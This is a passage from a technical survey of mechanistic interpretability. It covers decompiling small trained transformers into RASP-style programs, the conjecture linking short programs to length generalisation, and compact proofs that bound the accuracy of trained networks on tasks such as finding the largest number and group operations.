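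To shrink the program, the researchers train a switch for each connection, penalising every connection that stays on and every departure from the original model's output. A connection that is off carries a learned constant. The researchers first prune connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so that they never have to write out the full program, and then prune single paths and score tables. Finally, they try to replace each remaining table or function with one from a small library, such as "key equals query" or "keep only the largest entry". This worked for 34% of the selectors, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the MLP functions. For the rest, a person has to read heatmaps.

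For a four-layer model that names the most frequent letter in a string, the 16,201,616 lines shrank to three. Apart from the handling of special tokens, they are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it gives every position so far the same weight, and averaging the one-hot codes gives the fraction of each letter. The second line uses each fraction as the score for predicting that letter. In effect, this computes `frac_prevs` for all letters at once. The full program for a one-layer model of the same task had 56 lines and was reduced to the same three lines.

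### Which models yielded a program

Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. They counted a model as generalising in length if it solved at least 90% of the inputs between 101 and 150 tokens. Decompilation succeeded if some program reached a match accuracy of 90%, meaning that it gave the same answer as the model, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of random inputs. They report these results for the best model for each task:

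| Tasks | Programs found for models that generalised | Programs found for models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks are copying strings with repeated letters, computing parity and adding binary numbers. The addition model solved only half the problems even at the lengths it had trained on, and the parity model solved 93.9%. The lack of a program is unsurprising when the network has not learned the task. Among the formal languages, one of the three models in the last column reached 88.3% on long inputs and narrowly missed the threshold.

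The five models that generalised but yielded no program all depended on real layer normalisation. One of them handled brackets nested at most three deep and was right on every test input, while the models for depths 2, 4 and 12 did yield programs. A short program for depth 3 exists, because changing the threshold in the depth 4 program would produce one. The failure therefore comes from how this network computes or from a limit of the method, and has little to do with the difficulty of the language.

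The perfect score in the first row is also partly due to selection. For each task, the researchers tried up to 108 combinations of size and training settings and kept the model that generalised best. They then fixed one combination for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained ten models per task from different random starting weights. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 gave a program, but the two groups were not identical. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, all ten generalised and seven gave programs. For finding the majority in three interleaved strings, none generalised, yet two gave programs. On a counting task, only one of the ten generalised or gave a program.

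When the method succeeded, it tended to find the same algorithm in different models trained on the same task. After pruning, the ten models trained to find the most frequent letter kept seven different sets of connections, but all of them led to the same program. The ten sorting models led to two programs. A program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each step, so models with different circuits can have the same program.

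Models that fail on long inputs may be hard to decompile only because the program has to reproduce their erratic answers there. The researchers checked this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but did badly on the longest inputs. When the program had to match the model only up to 50 tokens, the method found one for three of the six. A network can therefore solve a task well within its training range without any short program that the method can find.

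### The unexplained tenth

A 90% match is harder to reach on some tasks than on others. If the answer is one bit, such as the majority bit of a binary string, guessing matches half the time. On a task that outputs a sorted list of 100 numbers, one wrong entry makes the whole list count as a mismatch.

The most readable version of a program sometimes falls below the match threshold that its pruned version had passed. Putting in simple functions from the library lowered the match from 92% to 80% for one of the interleaved-majority models and from 94% to 86% for one of the counting models. These are exceptions, since the match stayed at 95% on average, but they affect the programs that people would find easiest to verify.

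A decompiled program may disagree with its model on one random input in ten, so a proof that the program sorts would not show that the network does. To prove that the network sorts, a verifier would have to work with the original weights and bound the effect of everything that pruning replaced with constants, including the difference between layer normalisation and its linear approximation. The program would still give a first guess at the network's modules.

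The researchers also chose tasks for which theory already suggested programs. They do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short D-RASP program, because its training data are too varied, but they think it may contain small programs for specific tasks.

### Short programs and long inputs

The choice of tasks is based on a 2024 conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that if a short RASP program solves a task at every length, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. The intuition is that training favours simple solutions, and one short program for all lengths is simpler than a collection of rules for particular lengths.

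This conjecture is about tasks. Huang and colleagues tested a further claim, that networks which generalise do so because they run such a program. One can hold without the other, since a task may have a short program that training never finds, and a network may generalise in some other way.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues ran the broadest test of the claim about tasks. Their algorithm decides whether a C-RASP program exists for a regular language. They trained models on 125 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, to predict the state of the language's finite state machine after each symbol. On languages with a C-RASP program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length, in tests of up to 500 symbols. On the other languages, it collapsed soon after 50 symbols. They restarted training up to 1,000 times per language until five models were perfect at the training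 lengths, then plotted the best of these, so the results show what training can achieve but not what is typical. They measured only accuracy and did not examine the networks' internals.

Two of their languages look almost alike. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, the other of strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers generalise on only one of the two, and the theory explains why:

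1. In the second language, a reader must tell the prefix a from the prefix aab, because another a may follow the first but not the second.
2. A single b completes the block from either prefix. A running count that returns to zero after every block must therefore have the same value at both points, and cannot tell them apart.
3. In the first language, the corresponding prefixes are b and bba. They need different endings, baa and a, so a count can differ between them.

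By this reasoning only the language with bbaa has a C-RASP program.

One formal language in Huang and colleagues' test seems to contradict a claim usually made alongside the conjecture, that models do not generalise on tasks without a program. The language contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. C-RASP cannot express it, yet the trained model was perfect up to 150 symbols. The researchers suspect that their test was too easy, since they had not designed hard cases for this language. If all three symbols are equally likely, the chance that a string ends in ten 2s is 1 in 59,049, so a network that looks back only ten places would almost never fail. The decompiler found no program for this model, as the theory predicts.

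### The same task, learned and compiled

Learned and hand-written programs agree most closely on copying a string without repeated tokens. The decompiled model uses two heads. The first stores, at each position, the token just before it. The second finds the position whose stored token equals the current one and copies the token there. To copy 14 23 6 9, a model that has just written 23 finds the position where the previous token is 23, and writes 6. Researchers call this pattern an induction head and had already found it in language models. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it as the RASP program for this task, and the decompiler expressed every line of it with functions from its library.

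Sorting turned out differently. The learned sorter has one layer with one head, and its algorithm is not the one that Tracr compiles:

| | Compiled `sort_unique` | Learned sort |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the task | replaces the whole list in one pass | writes the sorted list one number at a time, after a separator |
| First head | counts the smaller numbers | averages the tokens, with most weight on the next larger number |
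| MLP | decodes the count | sharpens the average into a single number |
| Second head | moves each number to its position | none |
| End of the list | the positions run out | nothing larger is left, attention spreads out, and the MLP produces an end marker |

For the input 10 15 4 9, the separator attends to the smallest number and the model outputs 4. At 4, the head attends most to 9, and so on up to 15.

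The two tasks are set up differently, and that alone could explain much of the difference. The compiled model must place every number at once, so it needs each number's rank. The learned model always has its previous output number as input, so it only has to find the next one and doesn't need ranks. The learned head also relies on graded scores, which RASP lacks. These scores let it pick out the next larger number. A RASP selector cannot do this because it evaluates each pair of tokens separately, and which number is next depends on the other numbers present.

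Suppose the score falls by 2 for every step away from the current number. If the last number was 9 and the list contains 10 and 15, then 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of 15. If the list contains 10 and 11, the weights are 88% and 12%, and the MLP has to turn this mixture into a clean 10. In the compiled sorter, the decoding MLP has only a few possible inputs, one for each count. The learned MLP's input depends on every larger number in the list, and with a vocabulary of 150 numbers there are more than 10⁴⁵ possible lists even ignoring order, too many for a verifier to tabulate. A contract would have to describe them together, for example by guaranteeing that the next larger number always outscores the others by some minimum margin. The published sorting program matched its model on 90% of inputs, which does not establish whether the network keeps such a margin on every input.

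Bracket matching shows closer agreement. The model for brackets nested up to four deep reduces to a program of four lines. One head gives all positions equal weight and so computes the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS. An MLP compares them:

- An opening bracket may come next if the opening fraction minus the closing fraction is less than four times the BOS fraction.
- A closing bracket may come next if the opening fraction is larger than the closing one.
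- The string may end if the two are equal.

BOS occurs once, so its fraction is the unit for one bracket. After four opening brackets, the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The difference between the first two is four units, and a fifth opening bracket is no longer possible. Weiss and colleagues' hand-written checker also subtracts the closing fraction from the opening one. The C-RASP program counts past violations as well, which the learned model doesn't need to do because it was trained only on valid strings.

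The models for depths 2 and 12 give opening and closing brackets unequal attention. Suppose opening brackets get twice the weight of closing brackets and of BOS. After two pairs of brackets, the head then writes 4/7 for opening and 2/7 for closing. The string is balanced, so the MLP has to treat a 2-to-1 ratio as balanced. This works, but the contract "the head writes the true fractions" is false. The replacement contract has to specify the ratio precisely. With 75 opening brackets, a mismatch of 1/75, or about 1.3%, between the head's ratio and the one built into the MLP has the same effect as one missing bracket. A compiled head avoids this by giving selected positions equal scores.

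Training can also produce an algorithm that few programmers would think of. In RASP, adding two numbers modulo 113 is a single elementwise operation once both are at the same position, and Tracr would compile it into a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task places the numbers around circles and adds them by adding angles. It uses identities such as

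cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

They called the procedure a Fourier algorithm because it represents each number by waves of a few frequencies. In the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that other networks trained on modular addition instead average the two points on the circle. The midpoint of points at angles x and y lies in the direction (x + y)/2, or directly opposite, so its direction still determines the sum. Its distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|, which is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite. Such a network needs several circles, so that a pair that is opposite on one is not opposite on the next. Zhong and colleagues also found that modest changes in a network's size or starting weights could switch it between the two algorithms, and that some networks ran several at once. A verifier therefore cannot tell which modules to look for from the task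 and training data alone.

### Training that can only produce a program

Decompiling comes after training and may fail. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted the network beforehand, so that whatever training finds is a program. Their models follow Tracr in giving each variable its own dimensions, using MLPs as lookup tables and reading BOS when nothing matches. They add further restrictions:

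- Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
- A table assigns one matching key to each possible query. If several positions match, an ordinary head reads the nearest one. A second type of head counts matches.
- Each MLP reads only two variables.

A choice such as "read variable 3" is discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust it directly. The method instead learns a probability for each option, samples from these probabilities during training, and gradually makes the samples more definite. After training, it selects the most likely option for each choice and converts the network into Python code that computes the same function.

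On a small task in which the model must recall the number that followed a letter earlier in the sequence, the method found the same two-head copying pattern that Huang and colleagues later extracted from ordinary networks. Friedman and colleagues also tried seven tasks from the original RASP paper, with sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Per-token accuracy was above 99% on five of them, including sorting (99.83%) and reversing a string (99.79%), but only 75.69% on listing the tokens by frequency.

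The learned programs are much longer than the hand-written ones. The best sorting program still has 635 lines after dead code is removed. Another sorter, with about 300 lines and over 99% accuracy, is a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one head attends to a 1 from early positions and to a 4 from later ones, and adjusts the output slightly based on what it finds. The form of the task cannot explain the difference from Tracr's compiled sorter, since both models have to replace the whole list in one pass. The restrictions on the learned model may explain it, because the compiled sorter depends on "smaller than", which is hard to express in a table with one key per query. When the researchers allowed several keys per query in early trials, accuracy was similar and the programs were harder to understand.

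Reversing a string is a cleaner case, since the restricted language can express a short solution for every length. One head finds the end marker and thereby the length, an MLP subtracts the current position from the length, and a second head reads the token at the resulting position. Training did not find it. With sequences of up to 16 tokens, three two-layer models that started from random weights reached 23% to 24%. Friedman and colleagues then set parts of the solution by hand and trained the rest:

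| What training had to find, besides the MLP's table and the output weights | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| nothing further | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| which variables the MLP reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| the first head's matching table | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| which variables the first head reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| the second head's matching table | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| which variables the second head reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

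The difficulty is mostly in the attention heads, where one missing choice can make all the others useless. Training may therefore never find a short program, even when one exists and the network can run it. Ordinary transformers, which do not have to make all-or-nothing choices, did better on most of the seven tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

The method also works beyond toy tasks. On a standard test of finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, the restricted model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. The restricted model's program marks a word as more likely to be a place if a preposition such as "at" comes before it. Nobody could write a complete specification for this task, so the program can't be proved correct as a whole, but narrower claims about it could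 still be proved.

These trained models give a verifier much the same information as a compiled one. The hard step is still showing that the program meets its specification. The argument that `sort_unique` sorts takes a few lines, but no comparable argument exists for hundreds of lines of heuristics. No such argument is needed for models this small. Eight possible tokens and at most eight positions give fewer than 20 million sequences, and running them all would show whether the program sorts correctly. The best sorter gets about one token in 600 wrong, so this test would produce a list of counterexamples.

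## Proofs about trained models whose algorithm is understood

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. The researchers worked out how the networks do this and used that knowledge in the proofs. The proofs apply directly to the learned weights, whereas a proof about a decompiled program does not carry over to the network the program came from.

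### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 as input and gives its answer at the last position. It has 32 dimensions and one layer with a single attention head, without MLPs or layer normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting weights. Training used 384,000 sequences per network, about 2.3% of the 16,777,216 possible ones. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

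Two 64-by-64 tables describe the head. The attention table holds the attention score for each pair of last token and number. The copy table holds the amount the head adds to the score of each possible answer when it reads a given number. The last token also affects the answer through a direct path that bypasses the head.

The networks attend more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.24 on average, whatever the last token is, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The copy table then raises the answer score of whichever number the head attends to. Positions and the direct path contribute little.

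The copy table works reliably only for numbers above about 6. Sequences containing only smaller numbers are about 0.01% of all inputs, so each network saw only about 50 of them in training. An average network gets about 13,000 of the possible sequences wrong, so no proof can show that it is always right. Gross and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

### How the mechanism shortens the proof

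Each proof has a general argument and a calculation on one network's weights. The argument shows that, for any weights in this architecture, the calculation never returns a number above the true accuracy. A mistaken idea about the mechanism can therefore lower the calculated bound, but the bound still holds. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Running the network on every input sequence takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

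**Sequences with three different numbers.** Take the sequence 7 30 50 12. Let A and B be the exponentials of the attention scores of 7 and 30, and let v₇ and v₃₀ be their rows in the copy table. The numbers 50 and 12 contribute S to the weighted sum and T to the total weight. Leaving positions aside, the head outputs

(S + A v₇ + B v₃₀) / (T + A + B)

This is a weighted average of its outputs for 7 7 50 12 and 30 30 50 12, which are

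(S + 2A v₇) / (T + 2A) and (S + 2B v₃₀) / (T + 2B)

Suppose the model outputs 50, the largest number, for two sequences that have the same last number and each contain one other number. It then also outputs 50 for a sequence that mixes those other numbers. The verifier therefore needs to check only the sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The calculation assumes the worst order to account for the small effects of position. It takes about 2²⁵ operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

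**Numbers far below the largest.** The next saving uses the fact that attention grows with the number. If the head reads only the largest number, the right answer typically leads by at least 7. Reading another number can typically add up to about 43 to a wrong answer, but its weight shrinks with its distance from the largest number:

| Distance below the largest number | Weight relative to the largest | Most it can add to a wrong answer |
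|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.3 |

Three numbers that are each at least 3 below the largest can add about 3.3 in total, which is less than the lead of 7. So it does not matter what the head copies from them, and the calculation assumes the worst case for all three at once. It does not cover sequences in which another number comes too close to the largest. In the network studied most closely, this excludes about 6.9% of all sequences.

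To avoid checking every combination, the calculation finds the worst case of each part of the network separately. These worst cases may be unable to occur together, which can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving the average effect of y from one part to the other. Without this step, the accuracy they can prove falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

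Each score in the attention table depends almost entirely on the number being read, so the table is close to one column multiplied by one row. This main component is about 600 times larger than the next. The calculation can use the main component exactly and bound the rest.

Altogether they tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The table gives the averages for five of them:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
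|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the numbers far below the largest | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention table and the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Also avoid multiplying out what the simplification leaves over | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last two proofs save almost no computation at this size because Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for the copy table, which accounts for most of the work.

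A result of 95.3% means the calculation proves the answer right for that share of sequences and leaves the others undecided. With four numbers, a verifier could run the model on the remaining 800,000 or so. With 20 numbers that is impossible, since running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The three-number proof took under two minutes for these longer sequences and proved the answer right for 88.4% of them. Gross and colleagues tested it on 604 further networks. In the task with ten numbers, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 raised the number of operations from 2²⁸ to 2³¹, as expected because it grows with the cube of the vocabulary.

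### Small errors and large bounds

The attention table is the product of four learned matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main components from each, the remainders looked like random noise. In one network, this leftover changes the difference between two scores in a row by at most 1.85. On the same scale, a step of 1 in the number being read is worth about 7. The leftover is therefore small, but the verifier can know this only by multiplying out the matrices, the work that the shorter proof was meant to avoid. Cheaper methods must allow for the errors in the four matrices reinforcing each other:

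| How to bound the leftover | Bound | Equivalent steps in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the entries one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the matrices' overall sizes (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

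With a bound of 97, the proof must allow for noise large enough to cancel a lead of 14. The largest number leads all the others by more than 14 in only about 36% of sequences. When Gross and colleagues used this bound, the accuracy they could prove for this network fell from 63.5% to 29.3%.

The bound grew this much within a single head, and a second layer could increase it further. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't accumulate in a network. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst cases, but such an estimate would no longer be a proof. Their current proofs are also incomplete because the argument is about real numbers while the calculation runs in floating point. The paper leaves bounding the rounding error to future work.

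A compiled head has no such leftover, and a selected position leads the others by at least 50 points. In the trained networks, neighbouring numbers are only about 1.2 points apart, so even a small error uses up much of the margin.

### When an explanation does not fit

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to choose between explanations of networks that have one hidden layer and are not transformers. Each network takes two rearrangements of five objects and outputs the rearrangement that results from combining them. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 pairs, and all 100 networks answered every pair correctly.

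In one earlier explanation, each neuron responds in the same way to all members of certain families of rearrangements, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found more structure. In their account, the score of a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x. For the right answer, this combination is the rearrangement that changes nothing. The 120 candidates give the same 120 combinations for every pair of inputs, only in a different order, so the right answer always leads by the same margin.

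The proof uses this symmetry in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network from the weights, one that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs the idealised network on a single pair to find the lead.
3. For each pair, it bounds the difference between the scores of the real and idealised networks.
4. It counts the pairs for which the difference is smaller than the lead.

This is the rounding argument from the proof of `frac_prevs`, except that the lead replaces half the gap between fractions. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

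With their explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Most of the others got a bound near zero. They inspected the networks and found another 45 that did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the neurons it requires were missing. The average bound was 91.7% for the remaining 55 and 50.4% for all 100. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network.

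Interventions had not exposed this weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that had supported the coset explanation on a network that could not be working that way, and the results again seemed to support it. A bound of zero is not strong evidence against an explanation either, because the verifier may have used needlessly crude estimates. The networks without a bound were all perfectly accurate.

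*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight bound with little computation. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip and others (2024) also bounded the errors of networks trained on modular addition. Interpreting the ReLU units as approximating an integral let them compute the bound in linear time.

### Testing each step on samples

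For many networks, nobody has a proof of this kind. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose conditions that a researcher can test on random inputs. They treat an explanation as a program with one step for each part of the network. Each step comes with two translations, one from activations to the program's values and one back. All four conditions must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

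| Condition | What runs | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the network and the program, both from the start up to step i | their values at step i |
| Component equivalence | step i of the program, starting from the network's own values | the program's and the network's values after step i |
| Prefix replaceability | the program up to step i, then the network | the final answer |
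| Component replaceability | the network, with only step i replaced | the final answer |

Component equivalence resembles a contract that may fail on a few inputs, and these failures can add up when such contracts are combined. If ten steps each fail on 5% of inputs, and no two fail on the same input, the whole explanation fails on 50%. Ordinary contracts avoid this problem because they allow no exceptions.

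Palumbo and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The network reads ten clauses such as "x₀ or not x₂", built from five variables, and decides whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas. In their explanation, the first block collects the clauses. In the second, 34 neurons respond to particular choices of true and false, and a strong response from any of them produces the answer "satisfiable". They described these neurons in two ways and measured the failures:

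| Description of the neurons | Neuron states wrong | Final answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A list of choices that activate each neuron | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

Testing only the final answers would favour the lists, although they describe the neurons less accurately. Geng and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked circuits by faithfulness. The replacement test also depended on the researchers' choice to set active neurons to 2, although they counted any value above 0.5 as active. Without this increase, replacement changed 13.5% of the answers for the lists and 24.9% for the decision trees.

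The explanation of the first block matched the block on all 80,000 test formulas when order within a clause was ignored. By the 3/n rule, this supports an error rate below 0.004% with 95% confidence. However, replacing the block with its explanation changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. Palumbo and colleagues also tested the published explanation of a transformer for addition modulo 113. It passed when they treated two internal states as equal if both led to the same later results, but its second step failed on every input when they compared the states after rounding to one decimal place.

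### Proofs about parts of larger models

Somani's circuit for closing quotation marks shows how much preparation a proof about a model the size of GPT-2 can take. He replaced the attention head with a program, swapped softmax for a function that can give exact zeros, and removed layer normalisation. When he retrained small models around such a program, they recovered their accuracy by bypassing it. In one case the outputs were almost identical to those before the change, but the model no longer needed the program. In the larger model he therefore trained only the weights that have no effect when the program is switched off and froze the rest.

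Somani then proved that the circuit chooses the right quotation mark on 1,280 prompts, and that its choice stays the same even if every coordinate of the final residual-stream vector changes by up to 0.01. The second result can serve as a contract for the rest of the model. If someone showed that the parts outside the circuit never change a coordinate by more than 0.01, the proof would extend to the whole modified model on those prompts. He does not claim this, and the proof does not cover the original model.

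*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about attention heads in pretrained transformers from single inputs to all small changes around them. One example compares two heads in a network that is perfectly accurate on a copying task. Gradient-based pruning would remove the head with the smaller gradient, but that head is the one that tracks the repeated token under small changes to the input. Removing it makes the network less accurate on inputs chosen to cause errors.

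### Comparison with compiled models

| | Compiled transformers | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the module boundaries | the compiler's records | analysis of the weights, which failed to explain 45 of the 100 networks in Wu and colleagues' study |
| Leftover error | only softmax tails and rounding | small when measured, but up to about 1,500 times larger in the cheapest bound |
| Inputs covered | every input of the stated form | a proven share of the inputs, a declared list of prompts, or a random sample |
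| Growth of the cost | tables for each module, which add up across layers | the square or cube of the vocabulary in a one-layer transformer; unknown for deeper ones |

Several methods from the compiled proofs also worked on learned weights. Gross and colleagues checked tables over a few values instead of checking every sequence, as in the proof of `sort_unique`. Wu and colleagues compared an error with a margin. In both studies a failed proof was informative, like the missing 2/3 in Tracr's list of values, because it showed which assumption the weights did not meet.

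The frame condition carried over only in a weaker form. In the trained networks, position and the direct path have small effects instead of none, so the verifier must bound those effects, and the bounds use up part of the margin.

The networks that find the largest number also lack a step like the decoding MLP in `sort_unique`, which discards earlier errors, so the attention error passes directly into the answer. If a deeper trained network had such a step between its layers, a verifier could start each layer's proof with a small error again. Proofs about one-layer networks cannot show whether training produces such steps.
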